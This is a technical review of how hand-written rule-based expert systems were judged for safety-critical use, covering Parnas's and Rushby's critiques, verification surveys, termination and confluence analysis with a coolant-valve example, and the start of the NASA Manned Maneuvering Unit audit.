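# Reliability and Failure Modes of Hand-Built Symbolic AI in Safety-Critical Applications

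## What is a hand-built symbolic AI system, and what would make it reliable?

A hand-built symbolic AI system is a program that draws conclusions from knowledge people wrote down as if-then rules, facts, or linked concepts. The most common kind is the expert system, or knowledge-based system, which does a specialist's task. Research groups built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, and by the 1980s some were in routine use. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) gives as examples R1/XCON, which configured VAX computers for Digital, their manufacturer, and ONCOCIN, which helped doctors choose chemotherapy treatments. MYCIN, an earlier medical program from Stanford, identified the bacteria causing an infection and recommended drugs.

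In the 1980s, people also proposed using such programs in cockpits, spacecraft, hospitals and nuclear plants, where a mistake can kill people. NASA commissioned a study of how to assure the programs' quality. Rushby (1988) wrote the study, *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, with "intelligent cockpit aids" for airliners in mind, chiefly programs to monitor and diagnose equipment faults and to advise on fuel and thrust. He reported that none of these aids existed yet.

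Ordinary software also contains knowledge, but embeds it in procedures. Rushby illustrates the difference with a program that converts temperatures. A conventional version has one line of code for converting Fahrenheit to Celsius and another for the reverse, and the programmer decides in advance when each line runs. A knowledge-based version stores a single equation, C = (F − 32) × 5/9, without instructions for using it, and a separate reasoning component solves it for whichever quantity is missing. This separation of knowledge from its use is the main attraction of the approach, but it also causes a fair share of its problems.

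### Rules, memory and engine

The most common way to write the knowledge down is as rules. The mathematician Emil Post proposed systems of this sort in 1943 as a general model of computation, and *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, by Davis and King, describes the basic three-part design that later programs share. The rule base is the set of if-then rules. The working memory holds the system's current facts. The inference engine is the program that compares the rules with those facts and carries out the rules that apply.

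Here is a toy rule base for a cooling circuit:

1. If the pressure is low and the pump is on, suspect a leak.
2. If there is a suspected leak and the valve is open, close the valve.
3. If the temperature is high and the valve is closed, open the valve.

The engine repeats three steps, which Brachman and Levesque (2005) call recognize, resolve and act. It matches rules against working memory, selects which to fire, and fires them, which means carrying out their "then" parts. Suppose working memory starts with four facts: the pressure is low, the pump is on, the valve is open, and the temperature is normal.

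The engine first matches the rules against working memory. Both conditions of rule 1 hold. Rule 2 fails because, although the valve is open, no leak is suspected, and neither condition of rule 3 holds. The matching rules form the conflict set, which here contains only rule 1, so the engine doesn't have to choose between rules. It completes the cycle by firing rule 1, which adds the fact "suspected leak" to working memory.

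On the next cycle rule 2 matches, because working memory now contains the fact it needed. Rule 1 still matches, since the pressure is still low and the pump is still on, so the engine has to choose between them. If it picks rule 2, it closes the valve and replaces "valve open" with "valve closed" in working memory. On the third cycle nothing new matches, and the engine stops. In a real plant the sensors would keep updating working memory, and a changed reading would start the engine again.

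The policy for choosing among matching rules is conflict resolution, and designers have tried quite a few. Davis and King list five:

- fire the rule that comes first in a fixed order;
- rank the facts, and fire the rule that matches the highest-ranked one;
- fire the most specific rule;
- follow a network that states which rules take precedence over which;
- favour recency, meaning the rule that fired last or the rule that uses the newest fact.

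In the coolant example, an engine that prioritizes the newest fact picks rule 2, because "suspected leak" was just added. An engine that follows rule order would pick rule 1 again, which would add nothing new, so many engines bar a rule from firing twice on the same facts. MYCIN generally fired every rule in the conflict set instead of choosing one, because its designers wanted all the medical evidence considered.

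So far the engine has worked from facts to conclusions, which is called forward chaining. Backward chaining starts from a question. Suppose an operator wants to know whether to close the valve. The engine looks for rules whose "then" part closes the valve and finds rule 2. Rule 2 requires an open valve, which is in working memory, and a suspected leak, which isn't. The suspected leak becomes the new goal. Rule 1 can establish it, so the engine looks in working memory for the pressure and the state of the pump, and prompts the operator for whatever is missing. It doesn't check the temperature, because no rule relevant to the goal mentions it. MYCIN worked mostly this way. Davis and King think people find such a system's behaviour easier to follow, because it resembles one of the ways people reason.

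Rules in either scheme never call each other. Rule 1 doesn't refer to rule 2; it changes working memory, and rule 2 happens to match the result. Working memory is the only channel between rules and the only place where the system stores its state. An author can therefore add a piece of knowledge by writing one more rule and leaving the rest alone, which will appeal to anyone who has maintained a large conventional program. Davis and King even suggest demonstrating the rules' independence by removing them one after another, and expect that many systems would keep behaving more or less reasonably.

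The drawback is that the text of the rules doesn't show the order of events. Each rule is a readable sentence, but to work out what fifty of them will do together, a reader must keep all of working memory in mind and rescan the whole rule base at every cycle. Davis and King concede that a rule base shows what a system may know much better than how the system works. Readable rules don't guarantee predictable behaviour, though it's easy to assume they do.

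### Degrees of belief, and links in place of rules

Plain rules treat a conclusion as either true or false, but experts are rarely that certain. MYCIN therefore attached a certainty factor to each fact, a number from −1 to 1 for how strongly the evidence supports or opposes it. Its working memory might hold that a certain organism is *E. coli* with a factor of 0.8, that a culture came from the blood with a factor of 1.0, and that the organism is sensitive to penicillin with a factor of −1.0, which rules penicillin out. Rules also have strengths. An author who thinks low pressure with a running pump usually, but not always, means a leak could give the first coolant rule a strength of 0.7. The engine would then combine such numbers when several rules applied to the same question.

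An associative network stores knowledge as concepts, called nodes, with weighted links between related ones, rather than as if-then rules. For example, "leak" might have a strong link to "low pressure" and a weaker one to "worn seal". To find what is relevant, the program assigns numerical activation to the nodes it has observed and passes it along the links, a process called spreading activation. The nodes that end up most active are the candidates for attention. Rules and networks can also be combined. In ACT, the psychologist John Anderson's model of human thought, each rule's condition was itself a small network, and new input spread activation through all of these networks at once.

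### Rules of thumb and working models

The kind of knowledge people write down matters at least as much as its format. Rushby separates surface knowledge from deep knowledge. Surface knowledge consists of an expert's rules of thumb, each tied closely to its subject. All three coolant rules are of this kind. Rule 1, for example, links a symptom to a cause without including why the two go together. Deep knowledge is a model of how something works, with principles and laws from which a program can derive conclusions that nobody wrote down as rules. A deep version of the coolant system would include the volume of the pipes, the behaviour of the pump and the fact that water doesn't vanish. It could use these to calculate how fast the pressure should fall for a leak of a given size, and to detect readings that no leak could produce.

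Deep knowledge seems better for critical work, but many systems used rules of thumb, in some fields because there was little else. Rushby gives the example of medical diagnosis, where he judged even the experts' knowledge to be relatively superficial and saw little prospect of using anything but rules. Davis and King had already drawn a similar division based on the structure of the subject, arguing that rules suit a subject made up of many separate situations, such as clinical medicine, but are poorly suited to physics, where a few laws cover everything.

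Machines are a more hopeful case because their designers presumably have a good idea of how they work. The obstacle is speed. In principle, a program can diagnose an electrical circuit from a mathematical model by trying each combination of broken parts and calculating its symptoms until they match the observed ones. But a circuit of 30 parts, each either sound or broken, has more than a billion combinations. A rule of thumb gets to the likely answer in one step, provided its author anticipated the case. Deep systems also have difficulty deciding which model and which information apply to a given situation.

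### Advice and control

An expert system can either advise a person, in which case Rushby calls it a decision aid, or act directly, in which case he calls it autonomous. The coolant program would be a decision aid if it displayed a recommendation to close the valve and left the operator to do it, and autonomous if it drove the valve motor itself. The two kinds need different tests. A decision aid should mainly be tested on whether its user does the job better with it than without it, which depends only partly on the program's own accuracy.

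Labelling a system advisory may not lower the stakes. Rushby repeats some folklore that users either ignore a decision aid or come to rely on it completely, in which case it is effectively an autonomous system "with a human actuator". He cites no study for this, and it is surely too neat to hold in every case. Still, a designer who counts on the operator to catch the program's mistakes needs evidence for that assumption, as for any other.

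### What "reliable" means

Engineers use the word "failure" more narrowly than most people do. Rushby defines a failure as a departure of the program's outward behaviour from what its users require. A fault, or bug, is a defect inside the program that causes a failure under certain conditions. Rule 1 of the coolant system arguably contains a fault, because it relies on the pressure reading being correct. The fault does no harm while the gauge works. But if the gauge sticks at "low" while the pump is running, the system fails by closing a valve on a healthy circuit.

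Reliability is the probability that a program runs without failure for a stated time under stated circumstances. Rushby gives the invented example of a text editor whose reliability over eight hours is 0.97 when a secretary uses it and 0.83 when a hacker does. The program has the same faults in both cases, but the hacker runs into more of them. If failures arrive at a constant rate φ per hour, the reliability over t hours is R(t) = e^(−φt), and the secretary's figure corresponds to about one failure every 260 hours.

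For an aircraft that is nowhere near enough. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), began attaching numbers to system failures in 1982. Its current guidance for large airliners, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failure conditions by how bad their effects are and allows each class a maximum average probability per flight hour:

| Class | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
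|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | on the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | on the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last line is one in a billion per flight hour. A thousand airliners that each fly 60,000 hours accumulate 60 million hours, so at that rate a given catastrophic condition would be expected to occur 0.06 times over the whole fleet's life. The secretary's text editor fails nearly four million times as often. The FAA calls a function safety-critical only if its failure when the aircraft needs it would be catastrophic in this sense.

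The numbers are guidelines, and meeting them is not enough. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, and it treats a group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. This is a demanding requirement for software because three computers running the same rule base will all make the same mistake on the same input, so the extra computers don't protect against a faulty rule. Three pumps, by comparison, may well break at different times for different reasons.

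A manufacturer also cannot rely on testing alone to remove doubt about a complex system. The FAA accepts that exhaustive tests may find the design errors in a simple device. For systems with complex functions, it warns that such testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system might enter, or impractical, because it would require too many tests. The FAA therefore examines how people specified and built the system as well as how the finished product behaves.

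Researchers commonly divide that work into verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need. O'Keefe and O'Leary repeat the formula that verification is "building the system right" and validation is "building the right system". The gap between the two is unusually wide for expert systems because, as they point out, an expert system is both a piece of software and a model of somebody's knowledge, and no model is perfect. Suppose the specification for the coolant system consists of the three rules as the plant's expert dictated them. A verifier could prove that the program contains exactly those rules and that the engine applies them correctly, but the program would still close the valve if the gauge stuck.

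## Why were these systems judged unfit for critical work?

An early and blunt case against hand-written rules came from a dispute over missile defence. In 1983 President Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles useless. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, needed software that could tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at the warheads. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, a set of eight essays including one on AI, Parnas (1985) explained why he thought nobody could trust such software. He was a software engineer who had worked on programs for military aircraft, and he had just resigned from the panel that advised the programme on computing.

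Parnas distinguished two meanings of AI. The first was the use of computers for problems that used to need human intelligence. He admired some of this work, but thought the best of it relied on ordinary science and engineering. The second, which he called dangerous, was the technique of asking experts for their rules of thumb and writing a program to apply them.

He wrote that rules obtained by studying people "turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate". He described how programmers try out a program, find a case that its rules don't handle, add a rule for that case, and carry on. Because nobody designs the whole program, he argued, people usually understand it poorly and can't predict how it will behave or when it will fail.

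Suppose, for example, that the coolant system's pressure gauge has stuck and the program has closed a valve on a healthy circuit. The author adds a fourth rule: if the pressure is low and the flow is normal, suspect the gauge. The next time the gauge sticks, rule 4 matches, but so does rule 1. Working memory then contains both a suspected leak and a suspect gauge, and rule 2 can still close the valve. The author now needs a fifth rule to decide which suspicion takes priority, and has to work out how it will interact with the other four.

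Parnas offered little evidence beyond his own experience. He says that whenever he examined such a program closely, its rules covered a few obvious cases but failed in general, and its author had left the remaining cases as extensions for future researchers. He names none of these programs. People kept citing one success to him, a program for configuring VAX computers (evidently R1/XCON), but he had read that it had become a "maintenance nightmare". Tsai, Vishnuvajjala and Zhang (1997), in *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, report that it grew from 200 rules in 1979 to 17,000 in 1989. That growth fits his account of rules piling up, although it also suggests that Digital thought the program worth the effort.

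Developers gave a milder account than Parnas did. In *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program* (V&V stands for verification and validation), Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert surveyed 70 people, nearly all of them developers and most of them in aerospace. Of those who answered, 77% said that changes to their system only occasionally caused unexpected behaviour. But developers were reporting on their own work, and even occasional unexpected behaviour is worrying in a cockpit.

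### Ordinary software fails too

Conventional programs also have bugs, as defenders of expert systems could point out, and Parnas made this the subject of his first essay. An engineer designing an amplifier can rely on continuous mathematics. A small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so a few measurements reveal a lot about the values in between. Programs are not guaranteed to behave this way. They become usable through trial and error, and companies release them once new errors turn up slowly enough for managers to accept.

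He trusted rule-based programs even less than conventional programs with no clear structure. A well-structured conventional program at least consists of modules small enough to analyse one at a time, although he warned that their interactions still cause surprises.

In a July letter, McCarthy (1985), one of the founders of AI research, answered critics of missile-defence software. He wrote that AT&T's telephone-switching program had 50 million lines of code, compared with the 6 to 10 million instructions expected for missile defence, and had worked well from the moment it went into operation. He also argued that engineers could prove parts of a large program correct and test it in simulated battles more stressful than a real attack. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that large programs can't work without a full rehearsal, but it offers little support for expert systems, because his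 example was a telephone network and his letter doesn't discuss heuristic rules.

In *Validation of Highly Reliable, Real-Time Knowledge-Based Systems*, a plan for research at NASA's Langley Research Center, Johnson noted that people still found bugs in life-critical software already in operation, and she thought conventional techniques might be inadequate for such software. If so, rule-based programs needed better evidence than conventional programs had, but they generally had less.

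### Why passing tests proved so little

Rushby quoted Parnas in the introduction to his NASA study and then examined the causes in more detail. A tester who has tried a program on 200 cases wants to know how it will do on the next 10,000. Rushby considered this extrapolation very risky for AI software, because similar inputs may produce wildly different outputs. He blamed the way people developed the programs, as well as the programs' dependence on stored expert knowledge, their search methods, and shortcuts in their inference engines.

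In conventional development, at least on paper, each phase produces a document, and the team checks the next phase against it. Developers of AI software often worked by what Rushby called "tinkering", in which they kept modifying and extending the program with no stated objective that would show when it was finished. This weakens the evidence from tests in two ways. First, a test result applies only to the version tested, and a rule added later may match in cases that the old version handled correctly. Second, a developer who writes a new rule after every failed test can eventually get the program to pass them all, but the perfect score is then poor evidence of how the program will handle other cases.

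These systems also depend on expert knowledge, so anything the expert leaves out is missing from the program. Rushby quotes a warning from Denning that an expert system may exhibit important gaps in knowledge "at unexpected times". He also cites Cooke and McDonald, who reported ample psychological evidence that people often can't describe their own mental processes accurately. They added that the intended format influences what knowledge is collected. An interviewer who needs if-then rules will tend to record the expert's knowledge that way, however the expert actually thinks. *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods* describes the awkward position of the knowledge engineer, who must turn expertise into a program even though users can't say what they want and experts can't say what they know.

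Tests can easily miss gaps in a system's knowledge because the experts who supplied that knowledge often supply the test cases too. Under Johnson's plan, developers would ask experts for both the knowledge and examples of correct outputs. An expert who never thinks of a stuck gauge will supply neither a rule nor a test case for it.

Expert review seems to be a possible way to verify readable rules, since an expert can look through them and object. Culbert, Riley and Savely (1987), in *Approaches to the verification of rule-based expert systems*, thought panels of specialists, which NASA had used to review flight techniques in earlier programmes, would be an excellent way to check rules. They suggested that verifying a rule base might even be easier than verifying conventional code if developers documented the requirements properly.

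O'Keefe and O'Leary accepted that a small rule-based program may be easier to verify than a large one in Fortran, but they expected large expert systems to have the same problems as any large software project. *Designing a Testing Strategy for Expert Systems* (1988) calls a knowledge base "quite simply a huge non-modular program". Johnson says that people reviewing a knowledge base look at each piece individually and find it hard to picture how the pieces interact. Reviewers are also more likely to notice a wrong rule than a missing one.

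Even a reviewer who understands every rule may not know which one the engine will use. At many points in a search, several rules apply, and more than one may lead to an answer, possibly a different one. Rushby calls such systems nondeterministic, which is a little misleading because an engine with a fixed policy for conflict resolution gives the same answer whenever it starts from exactly the same state. His concern was that the choice of rule may depend on minor variations in the form of the input, or on irrelevant material in the knowledge base. A tester therefore can't assume that an untried case will produce the same result as a tried one just because a specialist would consider them alike.

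The engine may also draw conclusions that don't follow from its rules. Logicians call such an engine unsound, and Rushby attributed the problem to compromises made for speed. His example was Prolog, a logic-based programming language that has much in common with rule-based systems. When Prolog matches two expressions, it should check that it isn't defining something in terms of itself. According to Rushby, Prolog's implementers always left out this "occurs check" because it takes time.

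For example, suppose a program contains one true statement, that every part costs less than the assembly that contains it, and a user asks whether anything costs less than itself. The program could return yes only by treating some part as its own containing assembly, which the occurs check forbids. Without the check, the program makes that match and wrongly returns yes.

Most questions never trigger the defect, so a long run of correct answers is weak evidence that the engine is sound. Many developers also bought their engine as part of a shell, a ready-made package to which they added their own rules. O'Keefe and O'Leary report that people assumed the shell's developer had verified the engine. Specifications of what these engines did were rare.

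### Failures that nobody could recognise

Testers also have to recognise wrong answers, which requires a statement of what users require. Rushby found that AI software generally had no such written statement. Almost any output might look reasonable at the time, and an error might emerge only much later, when a pathologist performed an autopsy or a mechanic stripped down an engine. If testers can't recognise failures, they can't count them, so they can't estimate reliability.

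In a 1987 paper that Rushby quotes at length, Green and Keyes explained why the requirements were missing. Customers often bought expert systems without fully understanding their needs. Some left out a specification because they considered it too constraining or too expensive. When developers worked by showing customers one version after another, the requirements changed quickly or went unrecorded.

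In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 52% of the systems had no documented requirements, although 70% were in operation. Among respondents who gave an opinion, 96% thought their expert system was at least as reliable as typical conventional software, but without documented requirements, many of them seem to have had little basis for that judgment.

Green and Keyes saw several obstacles to using an expert as the judge instead. There may be no expert available, the expert may be prejudiced or not independent of the project, and the problem may be one that no human solves reliably. Parnas had the last of these worries about missile defence, where he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Tsai and colleagues point out that even when experts are available, they often disagree.

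Experts err and disagree, so it seems fairer to measure a program against the people it would assist or replace than to demand perfection. MYCIN, for one, compared well with specialists in a trial. But each program still has to be measured, because expectations can be wrong. In the survey, 79% of respondents had expected their system to be at least as accurate as the expert, yet 62% estimated that it was less accurate. Average accuracy also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a program makes. It might match specialists on ordinary cases but, on a strange one, recommend something that no specialist would consider.

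Green and Keyes thought the field was stuck in a circle: nobody required verification and validation of expert systems because nobody knew how to do it, and nobody knew how because, without a requirement, nobody had done it.

Taken literally, this claim was an exaggeration. The projects in the survey spent an average of 24% of their development effort on verification and validation, and an expert checked the knowledge base in 59% of them. According to the follow-up interviews, however, developers generally tested each rule in isolation and appeared to make no attempt to cover the interactions between rules.

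*Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, by French, Culbert and Hamilton, describes a four-day workshop for NASA developers that summarised more than fifty verification and validation techniques. When the instructors contacted a small sample of students several weeks later, the most common answer was that they had not yet had a chance to use the material.

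The consultants then worked directly with two groups. One was building the Bus Loss Smart System, which helped flight controllers spot electrical faults aboard the Space Shuttle. Its developers had considered testing finished once the program passed its simulations, which included about ten special cases. People in that group considered requirements "more of an enemy than a friend". The consultants helped them draft a requirements document and a design, but formal testing hadn't begun when the engagement ended, and the group didn't seem to keep up the new approach as well as the consultants had hoped. The other group never got as far as checking a program for correctness, mainly because the space station's design had changed.

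French and colleagues called the results moderately successful at best. They partly blamed the short engagement, which lasted only six to eight months. They also blamed the lack of any process to enforce the methods after they left, so ignorance of the techniques was evidently only part of the problem. Preece, in *Building the Right System Right*, later examined the known studies of how well these techniques work and found the evidence restricted and sparse.

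### Leaving a person in charge

Parnas expected a missile-defence system to leave people little time to intervene. In a cockpit or a hospital, the program can be limited to giving advice, which a person can reject when it is wrong. This argument for using the systems deserves more respect than the others because it doesn't depend on the program always being right.

This defence requires the person to notice the adviser's mistakes, so it fails if users either follow the adviser completely or ignore it, as in the folklore that Rushby repeated. Johnson gives a reason to expect complete reliance in emergencies. A pilot in trouble often has no time to consider how the system reached its conclusion and must follow its directions quickly and with confidence. If the pilot had time to work everything out, she argues, the adviser would not have been needed.

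When decisions are slower, people can plausibly treat a program's output as advice. A coolant operator with ten minutes and a separate flow meter can discover that the pressure gauge has stuck, and a doctor planning chemotherapy can compare a program's suggestion with the patient's records. The defence that the program merely advises therefore holds only where the user has enough time and another source of information to check it.

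The authority to overrule a program also doesn't help when the program misses a fault, because there is no warning to reject. French and colleagues ranked failure to identify a lost power supply as the most severe error the Bus Loss Smart System could make, though a flight controller might catch the fault by other means.

Labeling a program a prototype or an aid does not reliably limit its role. When Kelley and colleagues asked whether a system was a prototype or operational, one answer was that it was just a prototype but had many users. A program introduced as an optional aid could likewise become important without anyone deciding that it should.

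### Technique or habit?

Some of these objections concern symbolic AI itself, while others concern the people building it at the time. Culbert and colleagues mostly blamed development methods that made verification difficult, though they granted that expert systems had some inherent differences.

Kelley and colleagues came closest to quantifying the problem. They examined whether knowledge-based systems could meet 50 distinct verification and validation requirements for the software of Space Station Freedom, NASA's planned station. NASA had written the requirements without such systems in mind. Even so, 27 applied equally to knowledge-based and conventional software, and developers could meet another seven with existing processes. The remaining 16 were uniquely difficult or impossible for knowledge-based systems to meet.

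Nine of those 16 were hard because the requirements assumed orderly development phases or a detailed statement of what the system should do. Developers could in principle supply both, so these nine mostly reflect developers' habits. Tsai and colleagues note that many conventional, non-AI projects also lacked good requirements and a well-defined process.

The other seven are more stubborn, although two of them seem to owe more to circumstances than to rules. Independent checkers might have to rely on the same experts as the developers, and the programming languages had no common standards. The remaining five come from the form of the program:

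- a rule base has no obvious division into modules;
- without modules, it is hard to trace a requirement to the part of the program that meets it;
- nobody was sure what makes a rule base maintainable;
- response times are hard to predict;
- there are no paths in the conventional sense for a tester to cover.

Most of these difficulties arise because the rules communicate only through working memory, though this design also made it easy to add new rules.

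Rushby's four causes can be divided in a similar way. Tinkering is a habit, and unsound inference comes from a choice to favour speed, which an implementer can reverse by restoring the missing check. Dependence on what experts can articulate comes more from the problem than from the technique, since a programmer writing conventional code to diagnose infections would have to question the same doctors. Competition between rules, however, is part of how a rule-based program works, and even a developer with perfect documentation would have to deal with it.

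## How can a set of sensible rules misbehave when run together?

Each of the three coolant rules makes sense on its own. An operator might well close a valve to contain a suspected leak, or open one to cool an overheating circuit. The rules cause problems together when a circuit leaks and overheats at the same time.

Suppose the valve is open, the temperature is high, and rule 1 has fired, so working memory contains a suspected leak. The suspected leak and open valve match rule 2, which replaces "valve open" with "valve closed". The high temperature and closed valve then match rule 3, which opens the valve again. This returns working memory to its earlier state, so rule 2 matches again. The engine will keep closing and opening the valve until a sensor reading changes or somebody switches the engine off.

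The usual safeguards don't help. Barring a rule from firing twice on the same facts fails because each time rule 3 opens the valve, it adds a fresh "valve open" to working memory, which the engine treats as a new fact. Giving one of the rules priority fails because conflict resolution only chooses between rules that match at the same time. Rules 2 and 3 never do, since rule 2 needs the valve open and rule 3 needs it closed.

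The rule base contains no information about whether losing coolant is worse than overheating. The plant's expert may know the answer, but had no reason to mention it while thinking about either rule alone.

### Termination and confluence

Researchers check whether a rule set has termination, meaning that the rules always stop firing eventually, and confluence, meaning that the final result doesn't depend on the order in which they fire. Both properties must hold for every possible starting state, so a rule set that loops only when a leak coincides with a high temperature still lacks termination.

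Much of the work on these properties comes from database research, because some databases also contain rules that act automatically when the data change. Flesca and Greco, in *Declarative Semantics for Active Rules*, give an example that closely resembles the valve. One rule removes a project's managers when somebody deletes the project. A second puts a removed manager back if the department has no other manager. A third removes any newly added manager whose project doesn't exist. If somebody deletes a project whose manager is the only one in the department, the system keeps removing that manager and putting them back forever.

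The coolant loop is easy to repair once someone notices it. The author can add a condition to rule 3 so that it opens the valve only if there is no suspected leak. Rule 2 then closes the valve, nothing else matches, and the engine stops with the valve closed on a hot circuit. The expert still has to decide whether that is the right place to stop, but the system now reaches an answer.

Adding sensible-looking conditions to rules can destroy confluence. The rule for a stuck gauge is to suspect the gauge if the pressure is low and the flow is normal. An author who wants the system to settle on one explanation might change this rule so that the system suspects the gauge only if it doesn't already suspect a leak, and change rule 1, the leak rule, so that it suspects a leak only if it doesn't already suspect the gauge. When the pressure is low, the pump is on and the flow is normal, both rules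 match, and whichever fires first blocks the other. With the same readings, rule 2 goes on to close the valve if the leak rule fires first, but the valve stays open if the gauge rule does.

Even a confluent system can do something dangerous before it reaches its final state. Suppose the repaired coolant system starts with low pressure, a running pump, a high temperature and a closed valve, and hasn't yet recorded a suspected leak. Rules 1 and 3 both match. If rule 1 fires first, the system records a suspected leak and the valve stays closed. If rule 3 fires first, it opens the valve, then rule 1 fires, and then rule 2 closes the valve again. The final state is the same, but in the second case the system has opened a valve on a leaking circuit. Flesca and Greco set aside a further property, observable determinism, because their rules only insert and delete data. That reason doesn't apply to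 rules that move valves.

### Why no checker can handle every rule set

No program can determine, for every rule set, whether it terminates. Rules can express any computation, with working memory as the data and each rule as an instruction that runs when the right facts are present. A program that could check every rule set could therefore check every program, which Alan Turing's work in 1936 showed to be impossible.

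Suppose a checker could correctly predict, for every program, whether it stops. Somebody could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker predicts that it stops, and stops if the checker predicts that it loops. Either prediction about this program would be wrong, so no such checker can exist.

The same obstacle rules out a general test for confluence. For any program, one can build a rule set that can start in two ways. It can write "done" and stop, or it can run the program and, if the program finishes, clear what it left in working memory, write "done" and stop. Every order of firing leads to the same result exactly when the program finishes, so a perfect test for confluence could also be used to tell which programs finish.

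These arguments apply to arbitrary rule sets with unlimited working memory. The three-rule coolant system has only five true-or-false facts, so a tester could try all 32 combinations. This soon becomes impractical as facts are added, because 50 of them have more than a quadrillion combinations, and numeric readings add even more.

*Unrolling Cycle to Decide Trigger Termination* proposes a partial solution to the problem. Its test identifies some of the rules that certainly stop, which leaves the programmer with fewer to check by hand.

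### Drawing which rules can trigger which

In 1992 Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein published a test of this kind for rules in Starburst, an experimental database system. The test uses a triggering graph, in which each rule is a node and an arrow runs from one rule to another if firing the first could trigger the second. If the graph has no cycles, rule firing must eventually stop. An endless run would need an endless chain of rules, each triggering the next, and since the number of rules is finite, the chain would have to repeat a rule and so form a cycle.

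The graph for the original coolant rules has three arrows. Rule 1 can trigger rule 2 by adding a suspected leak. Rule 2 can trigger rule 3 by closing the valve, and rule 3 can trigger rule 2 by opening it. The last two arrows form the loop described above. An author could find it from the graph without running the program.

A cycle in the graph doesn't prove that the rules will loop, though. In the repaired system, rule 2 still closes the valve and rule 3 still requires a closed valve, so a simple version of the graph still has a cycle. But the system now stops, because rule 2 fires only when there is a suspected leak and rule 3 only when there isn't one.

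Baralis and Widom, in *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems*, criticise the Starburst method for comparing rules too shallowly. Two of their example rules, both about bank accounts, show how a closer comparison can help. One sets the interest rate to 0% if the balance is below 500 and the rate is above 0%. The other raises any rate between 1% and 2% to 2%. Both rules read and change the interest rate, so a shallow comparison can't rule out an endless loop. But a rate of 0% satisfies neither condition, so the first rule can't trigger either rule. The second can't trigger itself, because 2% is too high to meet its condition, so no cycle is possible. Their method automates this reasoning by expressing each rule's condition and action in algebra and working out how the actions can affect the conditions.

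Some cycles are real but harmless. Debray and Hickey (2000) point out that it is often natural for a rule to activate itself and still be certain to stop, and they give the example of a company that cuts its budget after a revenue shortfall. To prove that such a rule stops, one looks for a quantity that shrinks at every firing and can't shrink forever. If every cut removes at least $1,000 from a budget of $1 million, the rule can fire at most a thousand times. Formally, the proof needs a measure m, always a non-negative integer, such that m(W) > m(W′) whenever a firing changes working memory from W to W′. No such measure exists for the original coolant rules, because two firings bring working memory back to W and m(W) would have to be smaller than itself.

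Confluence needs a different test. The standard one for systems that rewrite formulas is due to Knuth and Bendix. It finds every pair of rules that can apply to overlapping parts of the same formula and checks that both results can still be rewritten to the same formula. For ordinary rewriting systems that terminate, this test determines whether the system is confluent.

Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, tried to adapt this test to expert systems and found that it can approve rule sets that aren't confluent. They give their example in letters, but it works just as well for a plant with these four rules, each of which removes the fact it starts from:

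1. Turn an alarm into a pump problem.
2. Turn an alarm into a valve problem.
3. Turn a pump problem into a call to the engineer.
4. Turn a valve problem into a call to the engineer, unless the plant is in maintenance mode.

Only the two alarm rules compete, and since both routes can end in a call, the set passes the test. But in maintenance mode, an alarm that becomes a pump problem still leads to a call, while one that becomes a valve problem leads to nothing. The test does not detect this because neither competing rule mentions maintenance. Priorities cause the same difficulty. A language without priorities or "unless" conditions would be easier to analyse, but Rushby and Crow thought programmers would probably not accept one.

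Baralis and Widom knew of little work of this sort on traditional expert systems, and said this was because termination and confluence matter less there than in databases. That explanation is hard to accept for a program that decides which thrusters an astronaut can rely on, though it may be fair for one that suggests a computer configuration to a salesman.

### A fault-finder for an astronaut's backpack

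The Manned Maneuvering Unit was a backpack that let an astronaut fly freely in space by firing jets of nitrogen. It had 24 thrusters and two complete sets of electronics and propulsion, called side A and side B. If one side failed, the astronaut could continue with the other, but if both failed, the astronaut had to call the Shuttle for rescue.

Pilots had to find and isolate faults by hand, which limited how they could use the unit. In 1988 McDonnell Douglas reported on a prototype program for doing this work automatically. The program was written in CLIPS, a forward-chaining rule language from NASA's Johnson Space Center. Rushby and Crow of SRI International, a research institute in California, then examined the program for NASA.

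The program works with a simplified version of the backpack. Normally both sides run in primary mode and share the thrusters. In backup mode, one side controls all the thrusters that still work. The program has a list of the thrusters that should fire for each command the pilot can give. For instance, when the pilot commands a positive pitch in primary mode, side A should fire two specific thrusters and side B none. The program compares this list with the signals that each side's electronics send, and treats any difference as a fault in that side.

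If it finds a fault in primary mode, it tests both sides in backup mode, starting with the suspect one. If both pass, it chooses the side that wasn't suspect. If only one passes, it chooses that one. If neither passes, it calls for help.

The authors needed 104 rules for this:

| Function | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| Correct thruster settings for each command and mode | 73 |
| Recovery after a failure of the electronics | 14 |
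| Printing and demonstration | 10 |
| Tests of the gas tanks and thrusters | 7 |

70% of the rule base is a lookup table written out as rules. Rushby and Crow found the tank and thruster rules too simple to be worth much analysis, so they concentrated on the rest.

### How the auditors tested it

They read the rules closely, with help from a checking tool that came with CLIPS and an ordinary text search. They also ran the program. To choose inputs, they sorted the possible ones into groups, aiming for the program to be either right about every case in a group or wrong about every case in it. They got one set of groups by tracing the different routes through the code and another by reading the program's documentation, then combined the two.

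This produced 11 groups: one for no command, one for several commands at once, and nine for single commands with different combinations of sound and faulty electronics. If the grouping is right, one test from each group is enough. But a successful test only rules out the kinds of error that the testers had in mind when they formed the groups, so Rushby and Crow didn't rely on the grouping. They wrote a generator that produced thousands of cases, tested seven groups exhaustively, and tried two to five cases in each of the other four.

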